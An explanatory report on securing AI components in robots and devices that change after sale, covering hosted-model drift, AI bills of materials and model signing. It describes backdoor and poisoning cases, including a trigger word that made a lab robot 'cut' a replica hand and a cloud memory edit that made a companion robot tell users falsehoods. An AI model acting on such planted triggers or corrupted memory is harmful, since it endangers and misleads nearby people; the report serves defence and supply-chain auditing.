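# Security of AI components that change after deployment in products and robots

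## AI components in devices and robots, and how they change after sale

An AI component is any part of a product whose behaviour comes from a trained model. The term covers the model file, its settings and add-on files, the software that runs it, and any model on another company's servers that the product calls over a network. Speakers, cars, toys and factory robots now contain such components, which can change within weeks of the sale. The maker may send a new version, a cloud supplier may replace the model behind a service, or the product may adjust itself to the data it processes. Any of these changes can alter how the product behaves and how easily an attacker can misuse it, so test results from before the sale may no longer apply to the product a customer is using.

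### The layers of a connected robot

Our example is a hypothetical manufacturer with 5,000 picking robots working in 40 warehouses. Each robot runs an object detector, which locates items in the camera image, and a grasping policy, which determines how the arm should move. The manufacturer built the policy by tuning a public vision-language-action model (a model that turns images and instructions into movements) on its own recordings of picks. Workers can speak to the robot, and a hosted speech service run by another company transcribes what they say. Each robot also tunes its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour without replacing the model. The adapter fits the policy to the shelves and packaging at that robot's site.

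The robot's lowest layer is its sensors, which include cameras, microphones and gauges that measure each joint's position. Above them is the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine and drives its motors. Neither usually contains a trained model, so neither counts as an AI component, but sensors supply the model's input and firmware carries out its output. Access to the firmware can also give an attacker access to everything above it. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* reports that the security researcher Andreas Makris found that roughly 6,000 yard robots made by Yarbo shared one built-in administrator password. Yarbo confirmed the core findings and began sending out fixes. Makris was concerned about camera views and Wi-Fi passwords, but administrator access to a robot would normally include its model files too.

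The next component is the software that loads the model, prepares each camera image for it and converts its output into motor commands. The model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does, are stored in a separate file. A maker has to track the software and the weights separately, because identical weights can give different results on different software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts a new graphics library or a new set of processors as a change to a model service even if the weights stay the same, since either can shift the output.

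Adapters are stored alongside the weights, as are settings such as the confidence at which the detector reports a box, the speed limit of the arm, the written instructions that a language model receives before each request, and the name of the hosted model to call. Some robots also store a memory of earlier conversations or tasks and feed it back into the model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, point out that a malicious instruction often loses its effect once the input disappears, whereas software can repeatedly retrieve a corrupted memory as if it were experience.

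The outermost layer is the hosted service, which in some products does most of the processing. When a user talks to Eilik, a companion robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab, the speech goes to servers in Beijing, where Alibaba's language model Qwen produces the replies. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, the independent researcher Sammy Azdoufal found that some of the company's cloud systems required no login. Through the exposed settings, he could switch a robot to a different model, change its voice and rewrite the instructions behind its personality. By altering the stored memory, he got it to tell its user that the Earth is flat. All of this took place in the cloud, and Azdoufal says an owner would have seen no sign of it.

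Published research concentrates on raw sensor input and the interface through which a model issues actions. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots that run on large AI models. Sensor input and the action interface each figure in 29 of them, while context and memory figure in two. They warn that these counts reflect researchers' attention, not the likelihood of an attack. The flaws at Yarbo and Energize Lab were in passwords and cloud settings, which is consistent with the prediction in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. Makers therefore need an inventory of every layer, usually in the form of an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in a system. The G7 cybersecurity agencies (2026) have published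 a common set of contents for these lists.

### Hashes, signatures, poisoning and backdoors

Two standard tools, hashes and digital signatures, protect files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. If the maker of the picking robots records the hash of the grasping policy that passed its tests, any robot can later compute the hash of the policy on its own disk and check that the two match. A digital signature shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The maker produces it with a secret key, and the robot checks it before loading the file. An intruder who can replace both a file and the list of expected hashes can defeat the hash comparison, but cannot forge a signature without the key.

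Both tools concern the file, but a file can be exactly what its supplier approved and still be harmful. Poisoning means supplying data or model changes designed to corrupt what a model learns. It can make a model worse in general or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* describes a backdoor that a Binghamton University team demonstrated on a wheeled laboratory robot. The robot used a language model to plan its steps and "cut" plastic fruit on request. When the request contained a secret trigger word, the compromised model directed the robot to a replica hand instead. Without the word, the robot behaved normally.

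The attacker in that scenario must influence the model before it reaches the robot's maker. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers this realistic because many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one from a third party. The invented maker is in a similar position because it starts from a public vision-language-action model. Ordinary testing gives it little protection because, as Liu and colleagues explain, attackers optimise good backdoors to leave normal performance intact. Tuning the model on the maker's own data may not remove a backdoor either. Their survey includes INFUSE, an attack focused on backdoors that persist through later tuning. If the maker signs a tuned policy that still contains a backdoor, the signature is valid and the backdoor ships with the policy.

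### Five kinds of change

Changes after sale differ in who causes them, in whether any file on the robot changes, and in whether the maker would know.

| Change | Who causes it | Does a file on the device change? | Would the maker know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from the maker | The maker | Yes | Yes, provided robots report which version they run |
| Supplier's change to a hosted model | The supplier | No | Only through the supplier's notices or its own tests of the service |
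| Learning on one device | The robot's software, from data at its site | Yes: an adapter, internal statistics or stored memory | Only if the robot reports it |
| Learning across a fleet | The maker, with contributions from many robots | Yes, when the combined model comes back | That the model changed, yes; whose data changed it, not always |
| Unchanged model, changed surroundings | Wear, new stock, different lighting, sometimes an attacker | No | Only by watching performance |

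An update from the maker is the easiest change to trace, because the maker picks the date and the new file has a new hash and a new signature. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots* reports that from December 2027, makers of connected products sold in the EU must supply free security updates for a support period of generally at least five years. The article also lists the update channel, along with cameras, sensors and wireless links, among the ways an attacker can get into a robot. The signature lets the robot reject a file that arrives through the update channel but does not come from the maker.

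When a supplier changes a hosted model, there is nothing on the robot to inspect. The maker of the picking robots never holds the speech model, so it has no file to hash. It depends on the supplier's announcements, and practice varies even within one company. Google (2026) records in its Gemini change log that it announced the end of the robotics model ER 1.5 on April 14, 2026 and shut it down on April 30. In July, it gave about a month's notice before shutting down the replacement, ER 1.6. Both were preview models, which a cautious maker would not build into a product. But Gemini 3.7 Flash was a general release, launched on August 13, and by October 8 Google was automatically routing requests for it to version 3.8. A product that requested 3.7 by name would still get answers, but from 3.8 and with no error. Google published the switch, so a maker who reads the log would know about it.

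Suppliers make other changes without publishing a notice. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 hosted language-model endpoints (addresses at which a supplier serves a particular model) from 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the service returned for the first piece of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 a year for each endpoint. At that rate, a robot that calls one such service for five years would go through about four changes. Rates varied widely between providers, from 2.2 a year at one to none on the 19 endpoints from OpenAI.

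These remain suspected changes, because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done, and the test cannot distinguish a new model from new servers. It also works only on services that return probabilities, which were about 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. When they asked four providers about particular dates, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. *Log Probability Tracking* gives good evidence that customers often cannot find out what happened, but weaker evidence on how often a model's behaviour changes in a way that would matter to a robot.

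*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months. Chauvin and colleagues note that this comparison was between versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it shows how much can change between versions, not that a supplier secretly swapped one for another. Suppliers do have ordinary reasons to make unannounced changes, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and new infrastructure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that a maker that monitors only failed requests will miss these changes because the service keeps answering.

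Some suppliers offer a partial remedy by letting customers stay on one version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini Transcribe* page lists dated snapshots of a speech-to-text model alongside a general name without a date. The device or robot maker can then decide when to move to a new snapshot, and the move can have large effects. Salama (2025), writing for OpenAI in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that the December 2025 snapshot produced about 70% fewer invented words than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o transcription models in an internal test with background noise and silence. He advises customers to rerun their key tests after switching. This is particularly relevant to robots because, as Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, two commands with the same meaning, such as asking a robot to "pick up" a ball or to "grab" it, can produce different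 behaviour. A speech service that words its transcripts differently could therefore unintentionally change how a robot's arm moves.

When a robot learns on its own, its files change, and the maker may not know. The picking robot rewrites its adapter using the picks at its site. Other products add to a stored memory or update statistics inside the model, as in test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts itself to incoming unlabelled data while making predictions. The maker wrote the learning procedure, but the site's data determine the result, so anyone who can arrange what the robot handles can influence what it learns. The hash check also becomes less useful, because the 5,000 robots will soon hold 5,000 different adapters, with no single correct hash to compare them with. The maker can still use hashes to verify the detector and the grasping policy, since those files stay fixed between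 updates.

In fleet learning, the maker combines contributions from many robots into a new model and sends it to all of them. The robots contribute recordings or, in federated learning, model changes, with the raw data staying on the device. The maker knows exactly when each update happens and which version results. In federated learning, however, it cannot inspect the data behind a contribution that seems odd, and a poisoned contribution from one warehouse could affect the robots in the other 39 warehouses.

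A robot's performance can fall even when none of its files change. *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists misaligned cameras, loose joints, overheating and wear alongside deliberate attacks such as false sensor signals, and stresses that accidents and attacks can corrupt a robot's data in similar ways and lead to the same unsafe movement. Drift is the usual word for a change over time in a model's inputs or performance, and it can happen without an attacker. If the picking robots at one site start dropping boxes, the cause may be a new kind of shrink-wrap, a dirty lens or someone interfering with the camera. Matching hashes would rule out a corrupted policy file but none of these three causes.

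### The security profile

Because a product can change by so many routes, its maker needs to track its security profile as well as whether its files are genuine. The profile consists of what an attacker can reach or alter, what a successful attack could make the product do, and which test results still hold. An agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, similarly includes a talk on extending device security to trust in how adaptive systems behave.

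An update to the picking robot's speech service can worsen the profile without any tampering. Suppose the maker tested the robot with a version of the service that returned nothing when speech was faint, and found that a person standing in the next aisle could not give the robot an instruction. The supplier then releases a version that transcribes faint speech correctly. Workers no longer have to repeat themselves, and every file on the robot has the same hash as before. But the person in the next aisle can now add words to the instruction that the grasping policy receives. More people can influence the robot than before, and the old test result no longer holds.

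Weaknesses outside a robot's AI model can undermine the robot's safety even while the model behaves as designed. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes ten weaknesses in the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, in parts that include its wireless set-up, cloud accounts and firmware. One of the robot's local services accepted forged commands.

A device update may also be unable to fix a flaw. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reports that a researcher found that a credential from one robot vacuum could be used to communicate with others in the same cloud region, because the rules on the manufacturer's servers were too broad. An attacker would first need physical access to one compatible vacuum. In 24 hours the researcher observed more than 1.5 million devices in one region. About 673,000 of them responded in a way that suggested they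 would accept remote commands, though this does not prove that each was open to attack. New firmware would not have helped owners, because only the manufacturer, SharkNinja, could change the rules on its servers.

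## Listing the AI components in a product and keeping the list current

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with the producer and version of each. It is mainly used to respond to newly discovered flaws. When someone finds a flaw in a common image library, a maker with an up-to-date SBOM can check whether its robots contain that library without taking one apart. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will oblige makers to supply free security updates, also requires them to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation.

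An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to this list. The existing entries are still needed because models run on ordinary software, which has the usual flaws.

### What an ordinary software list covers

The current baseline is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July with 17 partner agencies in the US and abroad. It has 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool. The other eight give each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm, and the other components it depends on. Ten of the 17 fields, including the hash fields, were not in the first edition, from 2021.

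CISA expects a new list with every new version or update of the software. It also expects the list to cover components inside other components, whereas the 2021 edition called for only the top layer. If a field is empty, the list's author should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

These rules suit program code better than model weights. CISA counts AI systems among the components a list can include, but it lets authors leave out files that are not code, and it defines the hash as that of an "executable" file, meaning a program a computer runs. The weights of the grasping policy are not a program, so a maker could reasonably conclude that its list must name the software that loads the policy but need not name the policy.

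That would undermine one of the main uses of the list. CISA says that if a component is not on the list, readers should be able to conclude that a new flaw in it does not affect them. This works for an image library, but if the flaw is a backdoor in a public vision-language-action model, the model may be missing from the list only because the maker left out files that are not code. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need more fields, but it adds none and refers readers to the G7's work.

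### The G7 list for AI systems

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group worked with the European Commission on "SBOM for AI", which it published in May 2026. The document lists 50 elements in seven clusters. The group intends makers to use them in addition to the ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example for the picking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, and how components relate to one another | Date of the list; the tool that generated it |
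| System-level properties | 9 | The system as a whole, including where data flows | Speech leaves the robot for a hosted transcription service |
| Models | 13 | Identity, origin, training and licence of each model | The detector, the grasping policy and its public base model |
| Datasets | 10 | Source, content, sensitivity and hash of each dataset | The recordings of picks used to tune the policy |
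| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Firmware; a link to the hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, known vulnerabilities | Filters on incoming instructions |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Results of tests with altered camera images; uptime |

The elements most useful to a device maker identify exactly which model a robot runs. The model identifier is a code that software can look up in a database, which is more reliable than a name because two companies can give their models the same name. The model version separates one release from the next. The model hash can distinguish two files that have the same version label. The group's example is a hash of "the weights or model file", which covers what the ordinary list leaves out.

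The model timestamp records the model's latest update, and the list has its own timestamp. If the model's timestamp is later than the list's, the list is out of date, and a program can check for this. Training properties describe how the model learned, and the group's examples include fine-tuning and continual learning. The picking-robot maker could use training properties to record that each robot's adapter keeps changing after delivery.

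The infrastructure cluster links to a hardware bill of materials, a similar list of chips and other physical parts. The maker needs this link if its older and newer robots have different processors, because it may install a different model file on each.

The robot maker can't fill in all of these elements for a hosted model. For the speech service, it has to enter the hash as unknown, as the G7 instructions allow. It can still record the supplier, the dated snapshot that the robot requests (if the supplier offers one), and the address to which the robot sends speech. Even these entries are difficult to keep current. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that sending a new list with every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It suggests customers could instead fetch the current list through an automated interface.

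The G7 working group says that the elements in its document "are not mandatory" and create no standards or legislation, though some jurisdictions may already require certain elements by law. The group expects to revise the elements, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, also describes the G7 document as likely to change as AI develops.

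The working group considered an element for how much a system decides on its own, which would help readers judge the damage a compromised system could do. It left this out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety rules. A maker whose model moves a robot arm near people would do well to include it anyway.

The 50 elements describe a model that a producer has released, with one version and one hash. None of them is for recording the learned state of an individual unit. The maker can use them to record that the picking robots learn, but not what the robot in aisle 12 had learned by last Friday.

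### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 elements describe what a list should contain, but the list also needs a file format that software can read. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and advises organisations to accept either. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, and version 3.0 added sections, called profiles, for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the standards body Ecma International has adopted it. The machine-learning version of CycloneDX has fields for a model's documentation, training settings and data sources.

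It is harder to establish how well SPDX and CycloneDX handle AI. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) argues that neither format can show that a given set of weights came from a given dataset and training program. It says SPDX treats datasets as ordinary outside files, while CycloneDX can list the parts of an AI system but not the training steps that connect them. However, the paper also proposes an alternative system.

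Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *AIGen*, saying that SPDX 3.0 directly represents datasets and the intermediate products of training. They have an interest too, since they built a tool that writes SPDX files.

Anyone can extend either format. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, added their own fields to CycloneDX 1.5 for the model file's hash, the quantisation level and the processor type. However, a customer's software may not recognise a supplier's custom fields.

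The robot maker's choice probably depends more on its tools and customers than on the formats, since both can store a name, a version and a hash. Using one format for the whole product matters more, because the same software can then search the entries for the firmware, the detector and the grasping policy together.

### Three ways to build the list

A maker can compile the list by asking its suppliers what they delivered, recording components as its own software assembles the product, or inspecting the finished firmware. CISA's baseline includes a "generation context" field, which records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build. This affects how much a reader can rely on the list, because each method misses different components.

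#### Suppliers' declarations

Only the supplier knows how it trained a model, so for the public vision-language-action model the maker depends on what the publisher has written down, which is often very little. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of about 2.9 million on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX list for each model from the publisher's page and files, and to score each list for completeness out of 100.

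The lists scored 54.31 on average, and none scored above 68.7. Every list contained the fields that the file format requires, but on average only 19.51% of the AI-specific fields were filled in. A training dataset was named in 39.35% of the lists, while 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% included an assessment of safety risks. Almost every list had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that wasn't placeholder text. A maker that checks only whether a supplier's file is valid would accept nearly all of these lists.

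The tool may have caused part of the shortfall. Several fields, including intended use and evaluation results, were empty in all 97,940 lists, which is hard to explain by publishers' habits alone. The sample also represents robotics poorly, because about 84% of the models generate text. The score measures whether a field has content, so a false statement counts as much as a true one.

Erfan and colleagues found a pattern that could help a maker choose a base model. Where the publisher cited both a research paper and a dataset, 49.04% of the lists gave technical limitations, compared with 7.16% where the publisher cited neither. The fields they report do not include a hash of the weights, but the maker can compute one after downloading the file. No declaration can settle whether the file is safe to use.

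#### The build process

Recording components during the build captures what the maker itself did, without relying on anyone's memory. AIGen, the tool from Pepe and colleagues, works alongside MLflow, a program that many developers use to log training runs, and copies settings and test results from the log. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, it has a language model read the source code and documentation and write a summary.

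The researchers tested AIGen on eight open-source projects from GitHub and Kaggle, including one on chest X-rays and one that predicts air quality. It filled in 124 fields, of which they rated 59% perfect and another 32% good, meaning they had only minor omissions. That leaves about 11 fields with serious gaps or errors. Fields copied from structured records, such as training settings, were consistently perfect. Most errors were in text generated by the language model, which sometimes invented details or lost context in long files.

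This early test of AIGen covered eight small projects, none of which was a device. The researchers themselves added MLflow to the projects and rated the results, and they have not yet run a planned trial with an industrial partner. AIGen logs missing required fields but doesn't stop, so a maker that adopts it needs its own check to keep incomplete lists out of releases.

Erfan and colleagues describe two other generators. ALOHA writes CycloneDX lists for Hugging Face models, and its developers evaluated it on 312 of them. AIBoMGen produces a signed list during training. Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that generators for ordinary software often produce different lists from the same input, because they interpret package files differently. A maker that switches tools may therefore find components added to or missing from its list even though the product hasn't changed.

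A build record covers only what passes through the build. It would include the hash of the public base model that the maker downloaded, but nothing about the data its publisher trained it on. It also cannot show changes made after the robot leaves the factory, such as a change to the hosted speech service or the weekly tuning of an adapter.

#### Inspecting finished firmware

The third method starts from the product as shipped. Safronov and colleagues describe tools that search compiled programs for version details, fragments of text and other traces of known libraries. These tools can reveal a component that a supplier forgot or chose not to declare. CISA suggests using them to check a list that the maker already has.

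The cited tools look for reused program code, and model weights offer far fewer clues. An inspector can compute the hash of a weights file, but the hash identifies the model only if someone has already recorded it. Fine-tuning or quantisation changes the hash, so looking it up will usually fail for a model that a maker has adapted. Inspection also cannot recover the training data, and for a hosted model it reveals only the address that the robot calls. If the firmware is encrypted, an outside inspector may find nothing.

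The robot maker therefore needs all three methods. It can get the history of the base model and the speech service from its suppliers, generate the entries for its own models during the build, and inspect the finished firmware for anything the other two methods missed.

### An entry for the grasping policy

The list needs separate entries for the original and quantised files of a model. The maker's training servers store each weight of the grasping policy in 16 bits. If the policy has three billion weights, the file takes up about 6 GB, which is too much for the robot's computer. The maker therefore quantises the policy, rounding its weights to a much smaller set of values. At 4 bits per weight, the quantised file takes up about 1.5 GB and does nearly the same job.

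The values below are invented, and the hashes show only their first and last characters.

| Element | Policy as trained | Policy as installed on robots |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | grasp-policy | grasp-policy-4bit |
| Version | 4.2 | 4.2, conversion 1 |
| Timestamp | 14 September 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Producer | The robot maker | The robot maker |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 7c1e…a94f | e203…58bd |
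| Derived from | Public base model 2.1, hash 51d8…0c37 | Grasping policy 4.2, hash 7c1e…a94f |
| Training properties | Fine-tuned on the maker's recordings of picks | No further training; rounded from 16 to 4 bits |
| Hardware | Training servers | Robot computer, revision B |

The hashes 7c1e…a94f and e203…58bd look unrelated, although one file came from the other. Hashes do not show how similar two files are, so the maker has to record the relationship in the "derived from" row.

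Suppose a researcher reports a backdoor in version 2.1 of the public base model. The maker searches its list for 51d8…0c37 and finds the policy as trained, which is linked to the installed file and then to the robots that run it. Without the link to the installed file, the search would end at a file that exists only on the training servers, and the maker might wrongly conclude that its robots were unaffected.

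An ordinary SBOM may have no obvious place for the link between a quantised policy and its original. CISA defines a relationship between components as one needing the other to operate, and the quantised policy runs without the original. The G7 version also allows the relationship "largely derived from", which fits. The G7's model description element also covers lineage, including the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned.

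Like quantisation, saving the same weights in a different file format changes the file's hash, and a new version of the conversion tool may change it too. The maker should therefore record the tool and its settings. It should also link each test result to the hash of the file it tested, because no robot runs the policy file as trained.

Quantised models can be as well documented as any others. Erfan and colleagues found that many of the 269 lists with the highest score were for models in GGUF, a file format that developers commonly use for quantised versions. Even these lists were only moderately complete.

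The number of entries stays manageable. If the maker releases a new policy every month and quantises it for two generations of robot computer, it adds 36 entries a year, 12 for trained files and 24 for installed ones.

### Recording what each robot learns

If each of the 5,000 robots saves a newly tuned adapter once a week, they produce 5,000 × 52 = 260,000 adapter versions a year, or about 6,500 for an average warehouse. CISA's rule requires a new list for each update, so a maker that treats every saved adapter as an update would need 260,000 new lists a year.

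The maker could list each new adapter as a separate entry. At 5,000 entries a week and 2 kilobytes each, a year's entries would take up about 520 megabytes, which is easy to store. Each adapter would appear in the same format as every other component, so the same software could search all of them. But the entries would be identical apart from the robot, the date and the hash. Among thousands of routine changes each week, customers and security staff could easily overlook an important one, such as a new version of the software that loads the models.

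A more compact bill of materials would list only the parts that the robots share, which are the base model, identified by its hash, and the learning rule. The learning rule is the software and settings that determine which picks a robot learns from and how much each pick can change the adapter. A separate log would store one line for every saved adapter, with the robot's serial number, the date and the adapter's hash. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a year of hashes comes to about 8.3 megabytes. The bill of materials would change only when the maker changes the base model or the learning rule.

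A hash in the log can confirm that a stored adapter is the one the robot saved on a certain date, but nobody can reconstruct the adapter from the hash. To rebuild it from the base model and learning rule, the maker would also need the site's data in the original order, and even then a different processor might give a slightly different result. So to find out why a robot began dropping boxes in March, the maker needs a copy of the adapter from March. If an adapter takes up 20 megabytes, a company with 5,000 robots would need 400 gigabytes to keep the last four for every robot, or 5.2 terabytes to keep a full year's worth, and could afford either.

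The log also depends on the robot reporting the correct hash. An intruder who controls a robot could make it send the hash of a harmless adapter while running another, so the log needs to be backed by hardware-based proof of what the robot is running. If the adapter changes continuously during the week, the log contains only the version at each save.

The compact approach is the better default for the picking robots because it keeps the list readable while the log still covers every robot. Full entries make sense for the few adapters that the maker copies to other robots, because copying an adapter this way makes it a separate release.

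Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) for systems that change in this way. They argue that people should be able to update an AI system's records without regenerating the whole list. TAIBOM splits the record into objects for datasets, training code, settings, weights and the running system. Each object has a version and a signed hash, and links connect the weights to the data and code that produced them. If one part changes, its new object can link to the existing objects for the unchanged parts.

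For the picking robots, this would mean a new signed record each week for the adapter and another for the picks it learned from, both linked to the existing record of the learning rule. The maker could then trace any adapter to a particular week's data, and checking the links would reveal a missing or altered record.

TAIBOM can show that data or weights changed after someone signed them. Its developers present it as a way to investigate poisoning, and it would help a maker find which models learned from a bad dataset. But it would not reveal misleading items that a person placed in front of a robot, because the data would already be poisoned when the robot signed it. Safronov and colleagues also point out that a component they call "trusted" is not necessarily secure.

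The framework does not yet settle how much detail to record about intermediate saved versions, such as the weekly adapters. It also leaves for future work how to withdraw approval from everything that depends on a component found to be compromised. These are among the most important questions for a learning fleet, where a backdoor in the base model would affect all 260,000 adapter records at once. The evidence for TAIBOM consists of four worked use cases and a comparison with existing formats, with no measurements of its performance.

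Radanliev and colleagues tested a system that captures the state of a model before it loads, while it runs and after it finishes. They used a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated version of the secure computing environments that researchers use for sensitive data. They report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" and a 63% reduction in manual oversight. A robot could similarly record its adapter's hash before and after each tuning session, so that a change between sessions would be detectable. The experiment does not show how well this would work on a battery-powered machine with a poor network connection.

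### Disputed fields and slow adoption

Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs from 2021 to 2025, is one of the G7 document's more prominent critics. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he said he liked much of it but found many of its clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" in a way that works across organisations. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) call the fields "security controls" and "model input-output properties" open-ended at best.

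In the picking robot's list, anyone who computes the SHA-256 hash of the grasping policy gets the same answer. Under "security controls", however, one supplier might write "input filtering" and another might attach 40 pages of settings. Both have filled in the field, but a program cannot compare their answers, and a person would struggle to.

The working group considers the document a first step. It says its experts chose the elements by consensus, offers its examples only as illustrations, and leaves the list open to revision. When a maker cannot obtain some information, Friedman and Leiserson recommend keeping the field and recording the gap as a "known unknown". They point out that many of the largest model suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret, so gaps will be common in the lists of makers that use those models. Recording a gap at least lets buyers see what the supplier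 has not disclosed.

Marking information as a known unknown accounts for what is missing, but it does not solve Friedman's original problem. A maker can mark a hash as unknown because everyone agrees on what a hash is. Deciding whether "security controls" is complete, partly complete or unknown is much harder when nobody has agreed on what belongs there. Friedman has the stronger case here, and a maker should first fill in the fields that have exact answers.

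Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a shorter set. Under their draft legislation, officials would consider 21 fields, including the name, version, supplier and licence of each model, a hash or similar identifier, and the model from which it was derived. Fields for intended uses and security controls would wait until there is an agreed vocabulary. Adapters appear only as an example under "model role", a field they consider too immature for a general requirement. They say such a list "cannot fully capture the state or behavior" of a system at a particular moment, so the robot maker would still need its own log of learned states.

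They attribute slow adoption mainly to the lack of broad agreement on the minimum that a list must contain. Governments have set broad goals for transparency, and SPDX and CycloneDX can store the data, but without an agreed minimum, suppliers do not know what to collect, customers do not know what to request, and software companies do not know what tools to build. Demand is also weak because few contracts or laws require the lists.

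They think tackling either problem alone would fail. A working group with no customers waiting for its results could become an academic exercise. If customers demanded lists before there was a common specification, each might ask for something different, and suppliers might resist the whole idea. They recommend that buyers start by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products, as the payment card industry already does for software, while a broad group agrees on the fields a list should contain.

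The evidence is mostly experience with ordinary SBOMs. The memo includes no survey of companies that have decided against AI lists, and Friedman helped run the earlier process that it presents as a model. There is some adoption, though. According to the memo, several companies sell tools or services for making the lists, and more than one major contractor claims to use them internally.

Their draft legislation would give officials 540 days to decide on the minimum fields and another 180 days to require them in government contracts, nearly two years in all. Private buyers could move sooner. The memo includes sample contract wording that requires a supplier to keep an inventory good enough to assess new vulnerabilities promptly. The picking-robot maker could put a similar clause in its contract with the speech service.

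## Checking models and data from suppliers

Once the robot maker knows which models its product contains, it has to decide whether they are safe to use. The maker can check the public model behind its grasping policy at six points between download and release, but a harmful model could pass any one of them.

| Stage | Check | What may still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before download | Identity of the publisher | An honest publisher may have used poisoned data |
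| On download | Signature and hashes | Anything that happened before signing |
| Before loading | File format that cannot run code | Harmful weights, or code supplied alongside them |
| Before tuning | Provenance of weights and training data | False or missing records |
| After tuning and quantisation | Behavioural tests and backdoor scans | A trigger that the tests did not include |
| On approval | Stored copy of exactly what passed | Flaws that nobody had yet discovered |

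### Model signing

The maker first has to confirm that the download page belongs to the intended supplier. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, by Nathanson, Lee and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025), lists lookalike models and providers as threats. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends using reputable publishers but treating everything from the web as untrusted.

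A signature connects a model's files to their publisher. A large model usually arrives as several files, including the weights (often split into pieces), the settings and sometimes program code. To sign the model, the publisher computes a hash of each file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. The signature covers only the files listed in the manifest, so if the publisher lists only the weights, an attacker can change the settings without invalidating the signature.

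To verify the model, the robot maker needs the publisher's public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. It should get this key from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls the page could replace both the files and the key. The maker then checks the signature on the manifest, checks that the hash of each downloaded file matches the listed value, and rejects any file that the manifest does not mention. It also checks that the publisher has not withdrawn the key, since anyone who steals the matching private key can produce valid signatures.

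Nathanson and colleagues tried the hash comparison on a quantised copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model. When they changed one byte of the weights, the check blocked the file.

Third parties sometimes quantise a public model, converting it to a smaller format, and upload the result. The original publisher's signature does not match the converted file, so only the person who converted it can sign it. That signature identifies the person but cannot prove that the conversion was faithful. A robot maker can avoid this problem by downloading the original model and doing the quantisation itself.

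A valid signature doesn't show whether the model was harmful before the publisher signed it. Suppose someone adds poisoned recordings to a public dataset in March, and the publisher trains on the dataset in April and signs the model in May. When the robot maker checks the signature in June, it is valid, even though the backdoor was already in the weights when the publisher signed them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise notes that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source. A valid signature does rule out tampering by the sharing site, the network or anyone who copied the model after it was signed, which leaves fewer places to look if something goes wrong.

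### File formats that can run code

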